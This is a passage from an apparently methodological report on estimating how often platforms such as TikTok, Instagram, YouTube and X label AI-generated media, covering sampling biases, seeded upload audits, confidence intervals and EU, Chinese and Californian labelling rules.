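The bias reverses if labelled posts are more likely to enter the sample. If 5% of labelled posts and 1% of unlabelled ones were flagged, the set would contain 30 labelled and 4 unlabelled posts, and the labelling rate would appear to be 88%. This could happen if checkers treat the platform's label as proof that a post is synthetic but leave doubtful unlabelled posts unresolved. Stanusch and colleagues avoided this by showing annotators only the pictures and videos, without labels or hashtags.

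A detector can also cause the reversed bias, because repeated sharing can destroy both the metadata that triggers a label and the traces that the detector recognises. If a detector caught 60% of the labelled posts in the example and 30% of the unlabelled ones, it would find 360 labelled and 120 unlabelled posts, so the labelling rate would appear to be 75%. Researchers can avoid this problem by posting material of known origin themselves, because the set then includes every synthetic post.

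### Noted posts on X

The largest public collection of flagged images and videos is CONVEX, which Chrysidis and colleagues built from Community Notes on X. They started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that flagged a post as misleading. They kept the notes that mentioned a picture or footage and retrieved the posts. This produced 66,135 note-post pairs with images and 86,131 with videos.

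To classify the pairs, they combined a keyword search of the note with the output of Gemma 3, a multimodal language model, which was given the post, the media and the note. If the two results disagreed, they ran the model again with the keyword result added to its input and took the majority answer. This method classified 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos as AI-generated. It classified most of the material as miscaptioned (60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos).

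The researchers checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" verdicts for images and 87% for videos. Agreement for the other categories ranged from 88% to 95%. With 66,135 pairs, chance would change the AI-generated share of images by only about 0.3 percentage points, but classification errors could change it much more. If none of the disputed images were AI, the share would be about 15%. If all the disputed images in the other two categories were AI, it could be as high as 21%.

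CONVEX counts post-note pairs, so a post with three notes can appear three times. Posts with AI images received an average of 1.78 notes, and those with miscaptioned images received 1.89. For videos, the averages were 1.61 and 1.85. If these averages hold for the pairs in the collection, AI accounts for about 17% of the image posts and 15% of the video posts, slightly more than its share of the pairs.

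These percentages describe posts that at least one note writer considered misleading, whether or not other users agreed. The writers are a small group, and Chrysidis and colleagues cite research showing that the most active tenth of them wrote about 58% of all notes. Notes are unlikely to cover an AI-generated landscape that misleads nobody, or a convincing fake that no note writer sees or recognises.

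A second study of Community Notes, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), found a much lower figure. It used only notes that other users had rated helpful. These covered 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, of which 6,024 (7.3%) contained AI-generated material.

The two results are compatible because the studies count different things. Almost a third of the posts without AI content in the smaller study had no picture or video at all. Its published percentages imply that about 9% of the posts with images were AI-generated. Its data also end before most of 2025, and about half of the AI images that Chrysidis and colleagues used to test detectors come from that year. Drolsbach and colleagues counted a post as AI-generated only if a helpful note referred to AI, but Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40% of notes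 on AI images don't explicitly mention AI.

### Search results and hashtags

Researchers can use search results to sample posts that nobody has flagged. Stanusch and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags from new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland, and examined the top 30 results for each query. On TikTok, 183 of 720 results contained AI imagery on 16 June 2025, and 161 of 690 did ten days later.

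The search words strongly affect what such a sample contains. AI imagery made up more than a third of the TikTok results for #pope and its Polish translation in Poland, but only about 5% or 6% of the corresponding results in Spain. The Spanish word "papa" also brought up videos about fathers, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that Spanish users post far fewer AI videos about the Pope.

Stanusch and colleagues report that 58% of the AI content in the first TikTok collection and 41% in the second had no label or other disclosure from the creator. TikTok probably did not improve that much in ten days. The second figure is also hard to reconcile with the country results, which count unique videos and put the disclosed share at 62% in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland. A more useful result for mixed media is that only 17% of videos combining synthetic and genuine imagery had a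 label, compared with 53% of fully synthetic ones. Creators had applied all but one of the TikTok labels.

Searching for AI hashtags finds more synthetic posts for the same effort, but from an unusual group of creators. Kuipers (2025) collected 12,315 videos from TikTok and YouTube Shorts this way for a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*. According to a later summary in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), about 52% of the YouTube videos and 38% of the TikTok videos carried an AI label.

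These percentages are not labelling rates, because some of the videos did not need a label. The hashtags included #aitools and #artificialintelligence, which people also use for ordinary videos about AI. Kuipers then reviewed a sample by hand and found that many TikTok videos had no label even though TikTok's rules required one, while YouTube often labelled videos that its rules did not cover. A creator who adds #aiart has already disclosed the use of AI, so even a correct labelling rate for these videos would probably be higher than the rate for posts meant to deceive.

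In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues measured the effect of the search words. For each platform, they collected posts for five AI-related keywords, such as "deepfake", and 15 keywords on subjects where false content could harm the public, such as "flood", "war" and "trump". After they removed duplicates and posts with several media files, 10,722 posts remained. The table gives the share of posts with an AI label.

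| Platform | AI keywords | Risk keywords | All posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 34% |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 21% |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 12% |
| X | 18% | 1% | 5% |

The last column depends on using five AI keywords and 15 others. Instagram's figure would have been about 47% instead of 34% if each group had contributed the same number of posts.

To estimate labelling rates, three of the researchers checked 500 of the posts for deepfakes. Following EU guidelines, they defined a deepfake as realistic generated or manipulated content that falsely appears authentic. They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts found with risk keywords, and 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. Labelling rates were much higher for posts found with AI keywords. The 33% figure is more relevant to deceptive posts, but it may not hold for the most convincing ones, because the researchers counted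 a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs. The platforms had labelled five posts in which the researchers saw no such signs.

Search results also favour popular posts. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues warn that a platform may return only posts above some threshold of popularity. On YouTube, a video with between 1,000 and 10,000 views is in the top 10%, so search results with these modest-looking view counts are far from typical.

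### When a detector defines the denominator

In September 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, searched Meta's public ad archive for the names of 509 companies. It ran its own detector on 37,768 images and videos, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). The detector flagged 3,379 (8.9%), only two of which appeared in ads whose text mentioned AI.

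The prevalence of 8.9% and the denominator of the disclosure rate both depend on the detector, but false flags could greatly change the prevalence while leaving the disclosure rate close to zero. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine files and misses no synthetic ones. About 1,800 of the flags would then be false and about 1,570 correct. Prevalence would fall from 8.9% to 4.2%. The disclosure rate would rise from 2 in 3,379 (0.06%) to 2 in 1,570 (0.13%), provided both disclosed files are synthetic. It would reach 10% only if all but 20 of the 3,379 flags were false.

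Missed files are a more serious problem for the estimated disclosure rate. If the detector tends to miss openly artificial images, and advertisers usually mention AI when they use such images, disclosure is more common than the study suggests. Resemble could test this by searching the text of the unflagged ads for references to AI.

Resemble also says that "Every rate is a floor", because the main scan ignored sound. In a smaller set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, 62 of 142 fakes were detected only through their sound. This is good reason to expect that the main scan missed some fakes, but its reported rate is a minimum only if it missed more fakes than it falsely flagged. Resemble also sells detectors, so it has an interest in high estimates.

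The study measured whether the advertiser's text mentioned AI, not whether Meta had attached an AI label, so it does not give a labelling rate for Meta. The sample also depends on the archive, which removes commercial ads in the United States once they stop running.

### Random samples

A researcher can sample a platform at random by guessing the IDs in its web addresses. Every YouTube video has an 11-character ID, and the site's search engine indexes the part before a hyphen separately. A search for a short random string can therefore find videos whose IDs begin with that string followed by a hyphen. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues compared this method with guessing complete IDs, which is much slower, and then used it.

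Each TikTok video has a 19-digit ID. The first half of the ID's binary form records the second in which the user posted the video. The researchers pick a random second, try tens of thousands of possible endings and record the videos that exist. TikTok's own research service is supposed to return random videos, but it is less reliable. In one audit, more than 55% of the videos it returned dated from a Saturday.

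*Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok* is a student project by Ye, Mehta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They compare creators' AI tags, TikTok's AI labels and a detector's verdicts on hundreds of randomly sampled videos, and treat none of the three as the truth. The abstract describes this design but gives no results.

The sample includes videos from before AI-generated video became common. Nearly all of these must be genuine, so the share that the detector flags would be a good estimate of its false-positive rate on ordinary TikTok videos. But newer videos may have different filters and compression, so the rate for them might differ somewhat.

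A random sample of uploads gives every video the same weight, but a few videos get far more views than the rest. On YouTube, about two thirds of videos have fewer than 150 views. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 videos have 100 views each, and 50 of these are synthetic. The other ten have 100,000 views each, and four are synthetic. Then 5.4% of the uploads are synthetic, but they account for 37% of the views. A researcher who wants to measure what people watch, rather than what they post, should weight each post by its views or sample from what users see.

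### Deleted, viral and repeated posts

Every method described so far can miss posts that disappeared before the researcher collected them. Chrysidis and colleagues excluded posts deleted by X or by the users who posted them, as well as posts from suspended accounts. If a platform removes harmful posts without labelling them first, the labelling rate among the remaining posts will be higher than the rate among all the original posts. In the example of 1,000 AI posts, losing 5% of the labelled posts and 25% of the unlabelled ones would leave 570 labelled and 300 unlabelled, which raises the apparent labelling rate from 60% to 66%.

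Posts that disappear before they are sampled could raise or lower the measured labelling rate. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their 75 deepfakes again two to four weeks later, four had disappeared, and two of those had carried a label. Researchers can reduce this bias by saving each post and its label soon after publication and checking both again later. The second check can also catch labels that a platform may add late. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on posts from well before current detection systems existed.

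Popular posts are more likely to be flagged because more people see them and might object. In CONVEX, AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as in the whole collection, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common. A study of only the most viral image posts would therefore find about 25% AI images, compared with 16% in the whole collection.

Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts received about 16% more reposts than other misleading posts, after allowing for differences in topic, media type and account. Part of that difference could come from which posts get notes. Chrysidis and colleagues report that the first note on an AI image typically arrives after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for a miscaptioned one. Perhaps an AI post has to reach more people before a note writer recognises it. If so, less popular AI posts would go without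 notes, and those with notes would be unusually viral even if AI posts in general were not.

When the same image or clip is posted many times, researchers must choose whether to count different items or posts. Suppose 50 different AI clips circulate. Of these, 49 are posted once each, and 25 of those posts have a label. The remaining clip is shared by 51 accounts, always without a label because its metadata is gone. Half of the clips have a label, but only a quarter of the posts do. The New York Times counted different fakes, which suits a study of how many fakes people made, but a platform's labelling rate concerns posts. In the AI Forensics study, about 31% of the TikTok results and 37% of the Instagram results were duplicates across queries and countries, meaning that the same post appeared in several searches. Counting such a post more than once adds no evidence about labelling.

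Several posts from the same account also provide less evidence than the same number from separate accounts. Of 140 unique AI videos that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok, 121 came from accounts that specialised in AI content. Such an account may label all of its videos or none, so a second video from it tells a researcher little that the first did not. The usual correction divides the sample size by

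1 + (posts per account − 1) × correlation

where the correlation is 1 if every account treats all its posts alike and 0 if posts from the same account are no more alike than others. With 100 AI videos from 20 accounts, five from each, and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 4.2. The 100 videos are then worth about 24 independent ones. Taking one video per account avoids the problem, but the result then describes accounts, and prolific ones count no more than occasional ones.

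### How many posts are enough

On Instagram, Stanusch and colleagues found only 13 different AI posts among the top search results. Three of them (23%) had a label. If one more of the 13 had been labelled, the share would have been 31%, and with one fewer it would have been 15%.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 3 out of 13, the Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is about 8% to 50%. The labelling rate on TikTok in the same study was about half, so the data do not firmly establish that Instagram labelled at a lower rate. For the 14 labelled deepfakes out of 43 in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the interval is about 20% to 47%.

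For larger samples, a simpler formula gives the margin of error on either side of the estimate:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of AI posts)

The margin is widest when the rate is 50%, so planners usually assume that value. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 97 AI posts. Halving the margin takes about four times as many posts, so a margin of 5 points requires 385.

These numbers refer to confirmed AI posts. Unless a detector narrows the search, checkers have to examine many more posts to find them:

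| Margin of error | AI posts needed | Posts to check if 25% are AI | If 5% are AI | If 1% are AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±10 points | 97 | 388 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 1,540 | 7,700 | 38,500 |

Random samples are rare in studies of labelling because they usually contain too few synthetic posts to measure the labelling rate precisely. At a prevalence of 5%, a random sample of 500 videos would contain about 25 synthetic ones. If 15 of them had a label, the 95% confidence interval for the labelling rate would run from 41% to 77%. Clustering by account would widen it.

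A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. The 26 flagged posts in the earlier example give a labelling rate of 23%, with an interval from 11% to 42%, which excludes the true rate of 60%. With 2,600 flagged posts and the same flagging rates, the estimate would still be 23%, but the interval would run only from 21% to 25%. A random sample of 97 AI posts would be far more useful, since its estimate would probably fall between 50% and 70%.

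### What flagged sets can establish

One well-documented post in a flagged set is enough to prove that a failure occurs, whatever a sample of other posts shows. The synthetic video of Haifa, for example, reached 700,000 views on Facebook without a label.

Flagged posts also show how labelling fails. Stanusch and colleagues traced a clip of a nuclear-looking explosion to a YouTube channel that specialised in synthetic explosions, where it carried a label. Someone then shared it on TikTok, without a label, as real footage from Iran. On Instagram, they found invented street interviews with Iranians whose only disclosure was the hashtag "#ai", hidden until the viewer expanded the description. A platform would need different remedies for these two cases. A varied collection is more useful than a representative one for finding such failures, because a random sample of a few hundred posts could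 easily miss a rare but serious type.

Flagged sets can track change over time if people keep flagging posts in the same way. Chrysidis and colleagues designed their process so they can repeat it whenever X releases new notes. The monthly number of notes on AI images and videos rose through 2025, with increases around the releases of new generators. The most obvious explanation is that there were more AI posts, though note writers may also have become better at recognising them. Many writers now cite chatbot answers. Among all the image notes in CONVEX that name a particular AI system, 47% mention X's own Grok.

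A change in flagging can look like a change in labelling. Suppose the platform in the earlier example still labels 60% of its AI posts, but a new tool helps users flag 10% of the unlabelled ones instead of 5%. The flagged set would then contain 6 labelled and 40 unlabelled posts, and the labelled share of the flagged set would fall from 23% to 13%.

Researchers can look for such changes by recording how many people write notes, how quickly the first note appears and which tools the notes cite. They can also compare the number of notes on AI posts with the number on miscaptioned posts. If both rise equally fast, note writers have probably become more active in general. If only the AI notes increase, either AI posts have become more common or people have become better at spotting them. Checking a small random sample of posts from each period by the same method could help distinguish these two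 explanations. Each sample would need nearly 390 AI posts to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the labelling rate from 40% to 50%.

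## Auditing labels by posting known material

In a seeded audit, researchers make synthetic images and videos, post them without disclosing the use of AI, and record which ones the platform labels. Because they made the files, they don't need a detector or human checkers to decide which posts belong in the denominator of the labelling rate. If 100 of their files should carry a label and they find labels on 40, the labelling rate for those files is 40%, unless they overlooked a label. In the study of Meta's ads that Rijo reported, the denominator was instead 3,379 files that a detector had flagged, rightly or wrongly.

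Researchers know the origin of the files they post, but they also choose those files, so the result shows how well a platform labels synthetic media only to the extent that the files resemble the synthetic material people post there.

### Running the audit

1. Choose the generators. The set should include the tools that people on the platform use most, and some that add unusual marks or none. Record the exact product and version, because a company's app and its developer tools may not mark files in the same way.
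2. Make the files. Realistic scenes are best, since most platforms require labels only on realistic content, and a dull subject is unlikely to mislead anyone. Before posting, keep a copy of each file and check it for metadata and watermarks.
3. Vary the device and the route. Upload one copy from a computer and another through the phone app, and send a third through a messaging app first.
4. Post the files with the AI disclosure switched off. This breaks the rules of most platforms, so spread the posts over several accounts in case a penalty on one affects its later posts. Note any warning that appears before publication.
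5. Wait, and check at fixed times, such as an hour, a day and a week after posting. Some labels arrive late.
6. Record what viewers see. Use a different account, look in both the app and the website, and open the description. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected by keyword, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without opening it.
7. Repeat the test every few months with new files from current generators, and with some old files kept unposted for this purpose. If the labelling rate rises for the old files too, the platform has changed. If it rises only for the new ones, the generators' marks have probably improved.

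The check in step 2 helps to locate failures. If a platform relies on marks alone, then:

labelling rate = share of files marked at creation × share of marks that survive until upload × share of surviving marks that lead to a label

With hypothetical values of 80%, 70% and 75%, the labelling rate is 42%. Someone who recorded only the labels could not tell whether labels were missing because of the generator, the upload route or the platform.

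Posting many copies from one generator adds little information, because software tends to treat similar files alike. An audit can instead post three copies for each combination of ten generators, two media types and three upload routes, which makes 180 posts per platform.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator published its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest was best at labelling images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

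Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record, but they did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore does not prove that a platform failed to read the data.

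Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%.

That interval treats the 105 images as independent, which they were not. LinkedIn, for example, labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Any test with equal numbers of files from the three companies would therefore have produced LinkedIn's 67%, however many files it used.

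The uploading device also affected the results, probably because some phones and apps convert a file before sending it, which can remove the metadata.

Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October, but part of the increase came from Google adding C2PA metadata more consistently. For example, a platform might label every marked file from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. In a test with equal numbers of files from each company, it would label 50% if OpenAI marked all its files and Google marked half. If Google then marked all of its files, the rate would rise to 67% without any change by the platform.

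The overall figures are even harder to compare, because October's total depends on how many posts went to each platform and the mix of tools changed. The five platform rates from March average about 46%, against 33% for all the posts in October. The clearest comparison is for TikTok, which labelled no videos from outside tools in October and about a third of the material from three outside companies in March.

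### A later audit with ten tools

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with a wider range of generators. They asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files. They posted all 17 from one empty account on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours they recorded the automatic labels and deleted the posts.

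| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Files missed in September |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) | Both from Kling AI, Luma's video |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | Both from OpenAI and Luma, images from Adobe, Kling AI and Runway |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | All from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling AI, Luma and Meta |
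| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | Videos from Grok, Kling AI and OpenAI |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Seven of these labels, six of them on Instagram, seem to have appeared only in the post's description. The rate drops to 49% for labels that viewers could see on the post itself.

Each platform labelled all the files from its own company's generator: Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube. This is a clear improvement on October 2025 for Google and Meta, though the result is based on only one or two such files per platform.

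Instagram's improvement is probably real. It labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies in Indicator's test. It also labelled Grok's files, which had C2PA metadata but no SynthID watermark. IPTC concluded in March that Instagram did not read C2PA, so Instagram has probably started reading it since then.

YouTube, by contrast, may have got worse. It recognised everything from OpenAI in March but missed OpenAI's video in September. However, the September video came from OpenAI's developer playground, so YouTube may have treated it differently from a video made in a consumer app.

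Luma's two files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. YouTube still labelled the video and Instagram labelled the image, perhaps because a classifier recognised the content or the visible watermark. The other files all carried a standard machine-readable mark, and the platforms labelled 34 of those 52 uploads, or 65%.

These results will date quickly. X's 41% may already be too low, given the expanded labels that Hutchinson reported it was testing by November.

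### What these audits leave out

All three audits mainly tested fresh, fully synthetic files, most of them from companies that mark their output. These are the easiest files for a platform to label. In the same study, Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on only 33% of the deepfakes they collected with risk keywords such as "war". The 33% includes labels that creators added themselves, whereas the upload test counted only automatic ones. Posts in circulation have therefore lost more of their marks than the 61% suggests, or come from tools that never added any.

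A fuller audit would add these groups of files:

| Group | What to post | What the labels would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked tools | Output from open-weight models without metadata or a watermark | Whether the platform can detect AI from the content alone |
| Handled files | Screenshots, crops and copies sent through messaging apps | Which marks survive ordinary use |
| Reposts | Files downloaded from one platform and posted on another | Whether a label follows the file |
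| Partial edits | Photographs from which AI removed dust or a person | Whether the label depends on what the edit changed |
| Mixed video | Real footage with a synthetic segment or soundtrack | Whether the platform detects synthetic parts |
| Genuine controls | Untouched photographs and conventionally edited ones | How often genuine posts get a label |

People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where they can often switch off any marking. Marking is also incomplete among commercial generators. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the practice as limited but growing, and most common for images.

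Rijsbosch and colleagues have already done the first half of a repost test by downloading their posts before deleting them. They found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file, as metadata and as C2PA data. A video might therefore get a label on LinkedIn if it was saved from TikTok but not if it was saved from Instagram. The next step would be to upload the downloaded files to other platforms.

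An audit can also test the invisible watermarks that TikTok announced in November 2025 for content made with its tools (TikTok, 2025). These should help when someone edits a clip and uploads it to TikTok again, but not when they post it on Instagram, because only TikTok can read them.

Partial edits are most informative in matched sets. From one photograph, a researcher could prepare an untouched copy, one with dust removed by conventional software, one with the same dust removed by AI, and one with a person removed by AI. If the platform labels both AI versions, its labels depend on the tool used. If it labels only the last, they may depend on the extent of the change. The researcher should determine beforehand which versions the platform's rules cover, since labeling the dust removal could be a mistake if the rules exempt minor edits.

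An audit needs genuine files as controls, because otherwise a platform that labelled every upload would score 100%. Researchers must know the whole history of each control, preferably by using their own photographs.

A small control group can't rule out a serious false-label problem. If a platform labels none of 100 genuine photographs, it could still be wrongly labeling about 3% of genuine posts. Suppose 5% of its posts are synthetic and it labels 61% of those. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly label 305 and wrongly label up to 285, so nearly half of its labels could be false. If a control does get a label, researchers can also test the correction process. Hutchinson notes that Instagram lets creators request a review, and an audit could record how long the review takes and whether it removes the label.

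A seeded audit mostly measures the first, automatic layer of labelling. A post from an empty account gets few views, and a platform may reserve resource-intensive checks for popular posts. Meta, for example, ran the detector behind its feed ranking only on posts with more than 500 views. A dull street scene also won't reach the policy staff who apply Meta's High Risk labels, and researchers can't responsibly post fake war footage to find out what those staff would do.

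### From generator rates to a platform's rate

A platform's overall labelling rate depends on which generators its users prefer:

platform's labelling rate = sum over all generators of (share of the platform's AI posts × labelling rate for that generator)

The table applies LinkedIn's March results, 100% for Google and OpenAI and 0% for Meta, to three invented mixes. It assumes that LinkedIn labels nothing from unmarked tools.

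| Google | OpenAI | Meta | Unmarked tools | LinkedIn's labelling rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 50% | 45% |

LinkedIn's software is the same in every row. An audit that gives each generator equal weight represents a platform where people use them all equally, and there is no reason to expect that LinkedIn's users do.

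Each tool's real share of AI posts is hard to find. A random sample of posts would reveal some generators through their watermarks but miss the tools that leave none. Researchers can still give a range for the platform's labeling rate. If 30% of AI posts come from tools they did not test, and the weighted rate for the other 70% is 67%, the platform's overall rate is between 47% (if it labels nothing from the untested tools) and 77% (if it labels everything from them).

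The results also need to be weighted by upload route. If half of the synthetic posts on a platform are screenshots or reposts that have lost their marks, and the platform labels none of these, every rate in the table is halved. Auditors should publish results for each combination of generator and route so that others can apply better weights later.

### Why platforms' own counts give no rate

TikTok's count of labelled videos rose from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to more than 3 billion, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*. The labelling rate also depends on how many videos should have been labelled. Three billion correct labels would mean a rate of 75% if 4 billion videos should have had one, but only 20% if 15 billion should have.

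The count is also an unreliable numerator because it combines labels from creators, TikTok's detection models and C2PA metadata, and some of them may be on videos that didn't need one. The increase from 1.3 to 3 billion could reflect better detection, more disclosure, more false labels or more AI videos. Because the count is a running total, it can't fall even if the system performs badly.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for AI labels. Of the four platforms they studied, only Instagram had usable data on synthetic media. About 9% of its reported decisions from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned such content, and nearly all of those decisions removed or demoted it.

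### What must carry a label

An audit also has to state which rule it tests. In August 2026, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube required creators to label realistic AI content, while X offered a label without requiring it. Instagram's rule did not cover still images until 2 December, so someone who posted a photorealistic AI image there in September without disclosing it broke no rule. Rijsbosch and colleagues could still test whether Instagram's automatic system caught such images, but not whether Instagram enforced its disclosure rule on them.

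Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, creates two duties for synthetic media. Companies that provide generators must add machine-readable marks to the output. Those who use generators professionally, whom the Act calls deployers, must visibly disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a mark hidden in the file does not satisfy the deployers' duty, because viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

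Rijsbosch and colleagues used the Commission's broad definition of a deepfake, under which the person, object, place or event shown need not exist as long as it plausibly could. An image of an invented stranger on an invented street can therefore qualify. However, the Act does not require people to disclose deepfakes that they make in a purely personal capacity and post on social media, or anyone to label content generated before 2 August 2026.

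Platforms have no labelling duty under Article 50 of the AI Act when they only host other people's content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that such platforms are not deployers, although The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* suggested that they do have a labelling duty. The guidelines, which are not binding, only encourage them to preserve marks. An unlabelled post in an audit is therefore not evidence that the platform broke the Act.

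The code of practice that accompanies Article 50 is voluntary. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 50, while other companies have to show this by different means.

The DSA is more relevant to platforms, though its wording is softer. It requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the Commission's election guidelines also recommend that a label stay on content when users share it on the same platform. An audit could test this by sharing a labelled post from a second account.

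China's rules go further, requiring both a visible label and a metadata label on AI-generated images, audio and video. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they took effect on 1 September 2025. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that they cover distribution in any public online space as well as generation. The September audit provides limited evidence of how platforms outside China treat such labels. Files from Kling AI and HappyHorse carried a metadata field named "AIGC", probably the one that Chinese law requires, but the four platforms labelled only 4 of 11 uploads.

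India issued its labelling rules in February 2026. An earlier draft had proposed labels covering at least 10% of an image. California's AI Transparency Act also applies to platforms. As passed in 2025, its amendment AB 853 requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to detect standard provenance data in uploads and tell users about it.

None of the three audits shows the full effect of the European rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and generators on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Meta's wider disclosure rule took effect on the same day. An audit in early 2027 could separate the effect of better marks from the effect of platform changes by posting both new files and files made before the deadline but never posted.
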